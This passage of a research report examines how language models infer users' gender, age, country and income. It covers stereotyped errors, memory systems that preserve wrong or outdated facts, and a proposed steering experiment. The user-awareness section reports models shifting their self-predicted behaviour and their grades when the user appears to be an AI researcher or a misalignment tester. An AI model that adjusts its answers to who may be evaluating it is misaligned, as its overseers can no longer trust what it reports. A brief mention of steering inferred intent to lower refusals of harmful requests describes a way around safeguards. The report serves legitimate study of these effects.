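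Those errors mostly ran in one direction. Llama mistook 165 of the 360 women (46%) for men, but only 56 of the 697 men (8%) for women. It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It also misplaced about a quarter of the Nigerians and almost half of the Pakistanis, often as American or British. By the paper's own counts, Llama placed only 113 users from all four countries in the US or UK. It misplaced about 140 Nigerians and Pakistanis, so they cannot all have been taken for American or British, although the paper's introduction describes them that way. Llama's precision for India implies that it also wrongly placed about 60 people there.

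More text did little to correct the errors about women. Llama correctly identified 46% of them from the first quarter of their messages and 50% from the whole history. If it had assumed "male" only for lack of evidence, the error should have shrunk more with more text. Its written explanations suggest another cause. In a sample of 600, Zaman and Garimella found that Llama tended to treat technical topics as male, technical skill as Western, fluent English as American and contemporary interests as young. These explanations may not reflect how Llama actually made its guesses, but they are consistent with its errors.

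### Whether the errors fall on the same people

A model relying on these stereotypes could misidentify a 50-year-old Pakistani woman who writes software as a young American man. If many users were misread in all three ways, the model might be using one default profile, like the European man that Holmov and colleagues' probes found in the average user vector. But Zaman and Garimella count the errors for each attribute separately, so we can't tell from the published figures whether the women misread as men were also placed in the wrong country.

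The overlap between gender and country errors would be easy to compute from their data. Llama got the country wrong for 19% of all users. If the errors were independent and the women were spread evenly across the countries, Llama would also have gotten the country wrong for about 31 of the 165 women it mistook for men. A count of 60, for example, would show that the two errors tend to occur for the same users.

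Even that would not establish a default profile, because technical writing is a cue for all three attributes, and separate guesses based on it would also cluster. A better test would check whether, among women with equally technical histories, Llama places those it labels as men in the West more often than those it labels as women. It would also help to ask for all three attributes in one prompt, since Llama answered each question without its other answers in context.

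Llama did make one set of errors about the same people whichever data it used. For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella repeated the test with Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. Llama did not place any of the 18 users aged 45 or over in that age group, either from these sources or from their chats. Age is unlikely to be equally hard to infer from such different kinds of text, so the errors probably come from the model's assumptions. However, a model that hardly ever answers "45+" would produce the same result without linking age to anything else.

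### Recognizing a person or a category

The people in the audit were strangers to the model. A famous user gives a model the chance to draw on knowledge of one individual, and Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether it does in *User awareness in frontier models*, published with Transluce in August 2026. They ran Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which includes the email address of a logged-in user in the model's input. They changed the address, the name of the working folder and a short memory file to present 280 different users, in four groups of 70:

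| Group | Name | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people in AI | Recognizable | AI organization |
| Invented colleagues | Ordinary | The same AI organizations |
| Famous people outside AI | Recognizable | None in AI |
| General population | Ordinary | None in AI |

Each famous person in AI has an invented colleague with the same employer, and each invented colleague shares a name with someone in the general population. This splits the total effect of a famous user into two parts:

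famous − general = (famous − invented colleague) + (invented colleague − general).

The first difference keeps the employer the same, so it measures the response to the individual's name. The second measures the response to the category of people who work at that organization.

The tasks had nothing to do with the user. Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded replies and answered borderline requests. When the user was a famous person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said than when the user was from the general population. Its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The invented colleagues shifted the results in the same direction but by less, so both the name and the employer had an effect. Fame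 alone did not seem to matter, since famous people outside AI raised Claude's confidence by only 0.24 points in a run without reasoning.

Differences between individuals were much larger than the averages suggest. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confidence fell by 5.0 points and suspicion of borderline requests by 7.3 points. For Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. These figures describe the model's response to a name, not the person. After correction for sampling noise, the standard deviation of the confidence shifts was 1.54 points among famous people in AI and 0.44 among the general population. A model that responded only to the category "works in AI" would not treat people in that category so differently.

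A sufficiently specific category can have as strong an effect as a famous name. When the researchers described some invented employees as people who test deployed Claude assistants for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence fell as much as it did with the famous names, and sometimes more. Switching reasoning off reduced this effect much more than it reduced the effect of famous names, so the two may work differently.

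To see whether other models behave this way, the researchers compared Askell with two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary users in 24 models from six families. In 22 of the 24 models, her name lowered confidence, significantly so in 16. It also lowered grades in 21 models (13 significantly) when the reply was presented one way and in 22 (12 significantly) when it was presented the other way. No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction. The employer also had a significant effect in many models, but it was smaller and less consistent.

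The users who produce the largest shifts differ between models. Among all 280 users tested on GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest shift, and Askell ranked 45th. An invented employee of the AI safety organization Redwood Research ranked second, but only 37th on Claude. With so many users, some high rankings are probably due to chance, but the invented employee's rank shows that a large shift doesn't prove that the model knows about the individual.

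Recognizing a famous person is a matter of recall. The training text already contains that person's job, opinions and reputation together, so the model can retrieve the combination whole, as it might retrieve a group profile for "female law-firm partner". The model has no such profile of the anaesthetist and has to build one from what she writes. These results provide little evidence about how it does that.

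### What assistants record about a stranger

An assistant with lasting memory can build a profile of an unfamiliar user over many conversations by saving short statements about them, searching old chats, or both. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 statements that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar figure, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

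GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 77% of the saved statements as stated or paraphrased from what the user had said, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the unsupported statements may have come from uploaded files that the judge could not see. A memory made mostly of users' own statements is good material for a model of the individual user, because specific facts should make stereotyped guesses unnecessary.

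Dash and colleagues also suspect that old memories shape new ones. On average, 70% of the words in a saved statement appeared in the user's messages and memories from the same conversation, rising to 84% when the researchers added memories from earlier conversations. But adding any text makes a match more likely, so a fair control would add the same amount of text from another user's memories.

Real conversations are harder to turn into a profile than the synthetic ones that most studies use. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used Llama 3.3 70B to list users' lasting attributes from both kinds of conversation, and human annotators judged 1,983 of those attributes. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations. They agreed only moderately, so the exact figure is uncertain.

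GPT-5.4 then sorted the doubtful attributes by cause. Of these, 53.9% were overgeneralizations, such as inferring from one translation request that the user is learning French. In another 16.1%, the model confused the task with the person. For instance, it concluded from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience, which is a failure of binding because the experience belongs to the invented applicant.

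Zhang and colleagues caught many of these errors by training a small classifier on the human judgements and sending the attributes it flagged back to the language model for revision. In a test on 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. Since the model could soften or drop a claim, this increase doesn't necessarily mean that it learned more about the users. The annotators also judged each attribute separately, so two accepted attributes could contradict each other, which means that such a list doesn't yet meet Sparck Jones's standard for a user model.

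### How a guess becomes a fact

Written memory could make a model's picture of the user more consistent, because every later conversation starts from the same notes. It could also preserve a bad first guess. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) found both effects.

One study simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a single respondent to a US census survey, so each combination of attributes came from a real person. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant, which wrote a summary after each one. In one of two conditions, the assistant read its earlier summaries during later conversations. After every fifth conversation, the same language model inferred all 24 attributes from the accumulated summaries.

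An evaluator rated the assistant's replies as more consistent with what the user had said before when the assistant had memory. Fewer replies relied on a guess unsupported by anything it had seen (7.1%, against 10.9% without memory). By the later conversations, the summaries also allowed more correct inferences. In 38.1% of replies, the assistant mentioned or presupposed a value from an earlier conversation, and few of those values were wrong.

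Wrong guesses about the user tended to last. Kaneko and colleagues instructed the assistant to summarize only what the user had said, but it also recorded details it had introduced itself if the user hadn't corrected them. The model often predicted these details again at the next check. For example, an anaesthetist asking about cars might not bother to correct an assistant that mentions "your colleagues at the warehouse", and the summary could then record that she works there. A guess made on demand in one conversation can therefore become part of a lasting picture of the user in the next, even if the model's activations never held such a picture.

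In ten further conversations, the researchers removed every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's replies. Users then stated 37 per 1,000 of those attributes for the first time, compared with 58 per 1,000 when the researchers left the replies unchanged. That reduction was 2.3 times what the effect on the user's next message alone would predict, so each mention must also have made later mentions more likely.

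Refusing to answer did not protect users either. When simulated users who had been told not to reveal their attributes refused to discuss health insurance, the model then leaned toward inferring that they had none. Uninsured users were 14 percentage points more likely to refuse, so the inference is partly justified for the group. But it also made the model wrong more often about insured users, whom it treated as typical of people who refuse.

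Another language model played the users, and real people might correct the assistant more often. In a pilot with eight human participants, memory again led to more inferred attributes for every participant. The main score counts correct attributes separately, so it doesn't show whether the 24 values are consistent with each other. But the model gave all 24 in one answer, so the researchers could check for contradictions, such as two children in a one-person household.

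### Corrections that do not spread

Kaneko and colleagues' users never moved house or changed jobs, but *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user's circumstances do change. It contains 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier one out of date without saying so, with both placed in long chat histories. In half of the reported results, the two messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up the electricity and water for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, if a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, the model should stop assuming that they cycle.

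This is a propagation test in which the model has the whole conversation. With separate guesses, it could handle the first kind of change but not the second. The table shows how often systems gave a correct answer when asked directly whether the old fact still held, and when given an ordinary request that depended on it, such as planning a week's commute:

| System | Direct question, same attribute | Direct question, other attribute | Ordinary request, same attribute | Ordinary request, other attribute |
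|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 69% | 71% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76% | 42% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 9% | 29% | 17% |

Gemini's 69% is hard to reconcile with strictly separate guesses, since it often worked out how a change in one attribute affected another. But all three models did worse when they had to make that inference, and in most cases worse still when they had to act on the change without being asked about it directly. Newer models may do better.

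Part of the gap may come from the scenarios. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the model is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives there, though the user could be on holiday. An individual model of the user would support less certainty here than in the case of the new flat, but caution would count as failure. A third type of question, which took the old fact for granted, has a similar problem. Gemini resisted the false assumption in only 30% of same-attribute cases and 14% of the others, but a user who asks how to maintain a bike they ride every day has given some new evidence that they cycle.

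In two Qwen models, Chao and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text draws on the others. The final question drew on both the old and new conversations, while the new conversation drew only weakly on the old one. The models therefore seem to have compared the two when the question arrived, as the on-demand account predicts, but attention weights alone cannot show that this comparison produced the answer.

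Separate memory systems did not solve the problem. When LightMem, the best of the existing systems tested, received new information, the three entries it retrieved included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It flagged only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update, so old and new facts stayed side by side. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), two other popular systems, Mem0 and Zep, do not re-examine facts that depended on an outdated one. Mem0 only overwrites or deletes the entry that conflicts with a new one, and Zep only marks single links as out of date.

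Memory systems that update too readily make other errors. *MemTrace* (2026) found that Mem0's updates could corrupt correct facts, for example by changing the date an artwork was made from August to October or by merging similar events. One test in *MemFail* (2026) checks whether a system treats liking pizza and liking ramen as contradictory and deletes the older preference. Making a record more consistent can therefore make it less accurate.

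Grundy had part of the remedy in 1979, because it stored a justification with every entry. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, revived that idea for language models. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, their system marks the old address as replaced, follows links to the entries that relied on it, and flags them for checking or keeps them only as history. In a test with 300 questions, switching off this propagation raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, though the difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues supplied the links by hand, but in the anaesthetist's case finding them is the hard part, because nothing in the conversation shows that the model guessed her income from the bus.

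Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a system that searches for such links itself. When a new fact arrives, it uses GPT-4o mini to decide which older entries the fact affects. When asked directly, CUPMem recognized outdated facts in 91% of cases where the new fact concerned the same attribute and 89% of cases where it concerned a different one. With ordinary requests, it scored only 32% and 43%, respectively, so keeping the written profile consistent did not ensure that the advice followed it.

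Users can't reliably make the corrections themselves, because the list an assistant shows them may be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited five commercial assistants with invented users and found that the visible lists contained about 20% less on average than the assistants had stored. Different questions brought out different attributes, and one assistant gave a birth date in reply to one prompt but said in reply to another that it didn't have it. All five could still produce some information after the researchers had deleted everything they could. If the anaesthetist deletes "works in a warehouse" from the list she can see, the assistant may still use that detail in its advice.

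## An experiment that would separate the accounts

No published study appears to have changed one inferred attribute of a user, measured all the others, and compared the results with the model's own probabilities. The protocol described here would do that. Its parts come from published work, but the combination is this report's own and is untested.

The researcher starts from natural conversations, because probes trained on phrases such as "I don't have much money" transferred poorly to such conversations. The labels are the model's own answers about 13 attributes of each user, as in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. The researcher needs to analyze ordinary chats and adversarial prompts separately, since mixing them could make unrelated attributes look linked.

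### Asking about one attribute and about two

The researcher asks the model about each of the 13 attributes alone and each of the 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs together, then asks conditional questions, such as how likely the user would be to have a low income if they were a woman. The attributes have 44 possible values in total, so assuming each value in turn and asking about the other 12 attributes takes 44 × 12 = 528 conditional questions per conversation.

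Each question should be asked in a fresh copy of the conversation, because asking them together can make the answers more consistent. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, bets at those prices cost 1.1 and return 1. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios were incoherent for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

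Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models lack a common representation that persists across chats. The result also means that agreement within one chat is weak evidence of a unified user model, because the model can read its earlier answers and make the later ones fit. In the protocol, all the copies receive the same text from the user, so their answers may agree more than the answers about future events did.

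Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, provides a way to measure the disagreement. He compares a model's direct answer with the answer implied by its parts. For income and gender, with two genders for simplicity, the difference is

r = logit P(low) − logit [P(woman) × P(low | woman) + P(man) × P(low | man)],

where logit means log-odds. Suppose the model gives 0.5 for a low income, 0.6 for a woman, 0.7 for a low income if the user is a woman and 0.4 if the user is a man. The parts imply 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58, so r is about −0.32.

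Potash tested seven recent models on other subjects, such as whether a factory will close, given reports from sources of uncertain reliability. The average size of r ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. He also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both averaged 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, which is not clearly above zero. Only the persistent part is evidence against a single set of beliefs about the user, while the random part is a reason to collect more samples.

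A pass-or-fail test of coherence would be too strict. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes to read 12 models' probabilities for statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, alone and in conditional form. At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent, but the median change needed to reach the nearest coherent set of probabilities was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject.

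The researcher should also ask about some attributes three at a time, because a model's answers could be coherent in all 78 pairs without fitting one picture of the user. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of "under 30", "low income" and "novice", and its joint answers imply that exactly one statement in any pair is true. Each pair is coherent by itself. But among three statements, at least two must be both true or both false, so no user could fit all the answers.

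### Changing one attribute in two ways

Next, the researcher changes one attribute. In one set of copies, the researcher adds a sentence such as "I'm a woman" to the user's message. In another, the researcher leaves the words unchanged and steers the model toward "woman" at the end of the message, before any question. The steering should be strong enough to move the gender probe's reading as far as the added sentence does.

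Changing each of 13 attributes and measuring the other 12 gives 156 shifts per method. These would break down the averages for Llama, where edits flipped the target attribute 78% of the time and the other attributes 37% of the time.

Existing tests of editing usually treat side effects on other attributes as errors. *RAVEL* (2024) scores a method on whether it changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. *MIB* (2025) reports that swapping the whole set of activations fails this kind of test completely because it changes every attribute. Separate guesses about a user would produce perfect isolation, but a unified model of the user should fail the test whenever one attribute is good evidence about another.

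Adding a sentence changes the words in the conversation, so the experiment needs a text baseline. The researcher trains a classifier to predict the model's answers from word counts, then runs it on each conversation with and without the sentence. If "I'm a woman" raises the classifier's log-odds of a low income by 0.3 and the model's by 0.5, word associations could explain 0.3 of the model's increase, leaving 0.2. Subtracting the baseline can understate a real link between gender and income in the model, because the classifier can learn that link from the model's answers. Steering needs no such correction because it leaves the words unchanged.

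The conditional answers give the shift to expect. If P′ is the model's estimate of gender after the change, then

expected P(low) = P′(woman) × P(low | woman) + P′(man) × P(low | man).

For example, the conditional answers for a low income might be 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men. Raising the estimate that the user is a woman from 0.5 to 0.9 should then raise the estimate of a low income from 0.50 to 0.58.

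This comparison distinguishes what a model has learned about people in general from what it applies to this user. A model with separate guesses may well have learned that women earn less on average, and its conditional answers would reflect that. But its estimate of this user's income would stay at 0.50 after the edit.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) summarizes many such comparisons by the correlation between expected and observed changes in log-odds and the slope of the line relating them. Its test sentences resemble what a user might write. For example, "I prefer reading social observers" is used as evidence about the speaker's favourite author. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.74 and the slope 0.46, so its estimates usually moved in the right direction but less than half as far as its own probabilities implied.

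Every model tested had a slope below 1. A slope of 0.5 after steering should therefore not count against a unified user model if added sentences produce a similar slope. These were base models, not trained for conversation, so chat models need their own benchmark. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) computes the same correlation for stated beliefs and probe readings. Doing this for user attributes would show whether the activations are more coherent than the answers.

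### Three attributes under four accounts

Suppose a user who has mentioned being a partner in a law firm asks for a hotel in Lisbon. The three attributes are gender, income and the goal of spending as little as possible. The researcher steers toward "woman", "low income" or "spend little", each time moving the relevant probe by 2 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The table shows invented shifts in the model's later answers, also in log-odds:

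| Account | Edited attribute | Shift in gender | Shift in income | Shift in goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guesses | Gender | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Income | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| | Goal | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Group profile | Gender | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| | Income | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| | Goal | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Individual model | Gender | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Income | 0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| | Goal | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
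| On-demand answers | Gender | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Income | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| | Goal | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The figures for the group profile and the individual model follow from the earlier example of the law-firm partner and the assumption that 80% of low-income users and 29% of other users want to spend as little as possible.

In the individual model, the job determines the user's income whatever their gender, so the gender edit changes nothing else. Income and goal remain linked, because a partner would have reason to look for a cheap hotel if their income were low. In the group profile, the gender edit raises the chance of a low income from 4.0% to 6.7%. The protocol uses log-odds because this change looks negligible in percentage points but is a shift of 0.5 in log-odds.

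The first row is the same for the individual model and separate guesses. Repeating the gender edit in a copy where the user never mentions a job would tell them apart, because only the individual model's estimate of income should shift.

A model that guesses about the user only when needed would undo most of the edit by drawing on the text again. An edit in the wrong place would produce the same result, so the researcher has to try several layers and tokens.

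Adding a sentence such as "I'm a woman" would distinguish the accounts less clearly, because it could raise the estimate of a low income by 0.5 under separate guesses, on-demand answers or a group profile. Comparing the two methods is therefore more informative than using either alone.

### Order, corrections and unusual users

The researcher then varies where the facts appear in the conversation. Reversing the order of the user's messages is the simplest test, but any difference could come from a lasting first impression or from extra weight on whatever is nearest the question. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) separates these effects by placing the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and filling the other places with identical neutral text. In this experiment, the evidence would be the user's job. The study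 takes the model's belief when the evidence comes first and subtracts its average belief for the three later positions. This difference was 0.49 decibans lower when Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning, a factor of about 1.12 in the odds.

*Elicitation Matters* (2026) adds a control in which a standard statistical model received the same observations in different orders. The statistical model always reached the same final state, but the language model did not, so the language model's sensitivity to order could not have come from the evidence itself.

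Another test uses natural conversations without rearranging them and needs no true labels. *Martingale Score* (2025) relies on the principle that a rational observer cannot predict the direction of their own next update. Suppose the model puts the chance that the user is a man at 70% after the first message in each of a thousand conversations. Later messages should raise some estimates and lower others, leaving the average at 70%. A rise to 80% would suggest that the model interprets new evidence in favour of its first guess, although the first guess may just have been too cautious.

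In the late-correction test, the anaesthetist gives her age and job only after the assistant has advised her about the car. The researcher compares the final estimates of all 13 attributes with those from a conversation in which she gave both facts at the start. If the language model holds one unified model of her, the two sets should match.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, found that the order in which models received information affected their performance on ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 42.8% of tasks when the clarification came after an ambiguous request, and 50.0% when it came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 45.7% and 55.4%. The researchers also looked for traces of the abandoned interpretation in the final answer, such as a report on a failed software release that still reads like a presentation to the board. In the anaesthetist's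 case, a trace might be advice that still assumes a tight budget.

Such traces could come from the assistant's earlier replies, which are still in the text and may mention the warehouse. A second version should replace those replies with neutral ones. Probes also need checking after the correction, because a direction that tracks income in the first message may no longer do so in the tenth. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a correction at the end only partly reversed earlier shifts in the activations.

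The last step tests users with unusual combinations of attributes. The researcher uses the model's joint answers to find pairs of values to which it gives a low but not negligible probability, such as 3%. A user then states both values, and the researcher measures the model's estimates of the other 11 attributes. If the separate effects of the two facts account for these estimates, the model has probably added together two guesses or two profiles. An effect that neither fact has alone would suggest that the model has combined them, as people do when they imagine that a carpenter with a Harvard degree rejected another career.

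The main outcomes point to the accounts as follows:

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Sentences and edits both shift related attributes about as far as the conditional answers imply, and a stated job removes the effect of gender on income | Individual model |
| Both shift related attributes, but gender still affects income after the user states a job | Group profile |
| Sentences shift other attributes, but edits shift only their target | Separate guesses |
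| Sentences shift other attributes, but edits at any layer hardly shift even their target | On-demand answers |
| Answers in separate copies disagree persistently across wordings | On-demand answers, or several fragments |
| A late correction changes the stated attributes but not the guesses that depended on the old ones | Separate guesses, or a group profile fixed at the start |
| Edits shift attributes that the conditional answers treat as unrelated | None: the edit is probably imprecise or damaging |

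### How the test could mislead

A strong edit may damage the model. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* rejected any edit strength at which the model failed to give a valid answer more than 15% of the time. Yan and colleagues found that their edited models' accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 percentage points, even at the greatest strength. Neither check would detect an edit that leaves answers valid but makes them more random. Such an edit would pull every estimate toward the middle, which would look like a set of links between attributes. The researcher therefore needs to apply random edits of the same size and record their effect on all 13 attributes.

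Leading questions are less of a problem here than in a single interview, because comparing answers before and after a change cancels out any constant push toward one answer. Conditional questions are more prone to bias, because asking about income "if the user is a woman" suggests that gender should matter. As a control, the researcher can ask the model to suppose something irrelevant, such as that the user was born on a Tuesday, and measure how far the answer moves. *BASIL* (2025) detects sycophancy by comparing the probability a model states after new evidence with the probability implied by its earlier answers. The same comparison could detect a model that follows the question's suggestion.

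Refusals can distort the shifts if researchers drop them. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer about political orientation in 14.4% of conversations. If an edit to gender made it refuse more often for certain users, the mix of remaining answers would change even if no estimate had. Researchers should count "no answer" as a separate outcome, and they can use indirect requests to see what the reply presupposes. Indirect requests are worth including anyway, since *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent can act on its stated beliefs even if those beliefs are not fully consistent as probabilities.

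Both methods also need controls for correlated cues. The added sentences should state one attribute as plainly as possible, and the steering directions should come from balanced conversations. The protocol can use a control from Yan and colleagues. When they compared one set of hints with two, they replaced the missing set with neutral text, which kept conversation length and the number of hints of each kind the same.

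Attributes can be linked in the model because they are linked in the population. The slope shows whether the model applies its own conditional probabilities to the user, and survey data can show whether those probabilities are right. If 60% of women in the relevant population have low incomes but the model answers 80%, a slope of 1 would mean that it consistently applies an exaggerated stereotype.

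### What would count as a mixed result

Of the 78 pairs, 10 link two of the five social attributes, 28 link two of the eight that concern how the user approaches the chatbot, and 40 link an attribute from each set. The researcher should calculate a separate slope for each of these three groups of pairs. A slope of 0.5 among the social attributes and 0.05 between the two sets would mean that the model links demographics to each other but infers goals and attitudes separately from them. The four attributes whose directions are nearly parallel need separate treatment, because they could raise the slope among the eight by themselves.

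Llama 3.1 8B shows a small sign of such a division. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* reports that steering the inferred intent from adversarial to benign lowered refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%, while steering gender from female to male lowered them only to 87%, the same as random edits. If inferred gender strongly affected inferred intent, the gender edit should have lowered refusals more than a random one. But this result covers only one pair of attributes, tested in one direction.

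With 156 shifts per method, about eight would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so a few isolated links are not evidence of a mixture. The researcher should choose the blocks in advance and confirm any difference between them in a second set of conversations.

After one message, a language model may be able to do no better than a group profile, but it could form a model of the individual user as the conversation goes on. To test this, the researcher adds facts about the user one at a time and repeats the gender edit after each. If the edit's effect on the estimated income shrinks as relevant facts accumulate, but not as irrelevant ones do, the language model is moving from a group profile toward a model of the individual.
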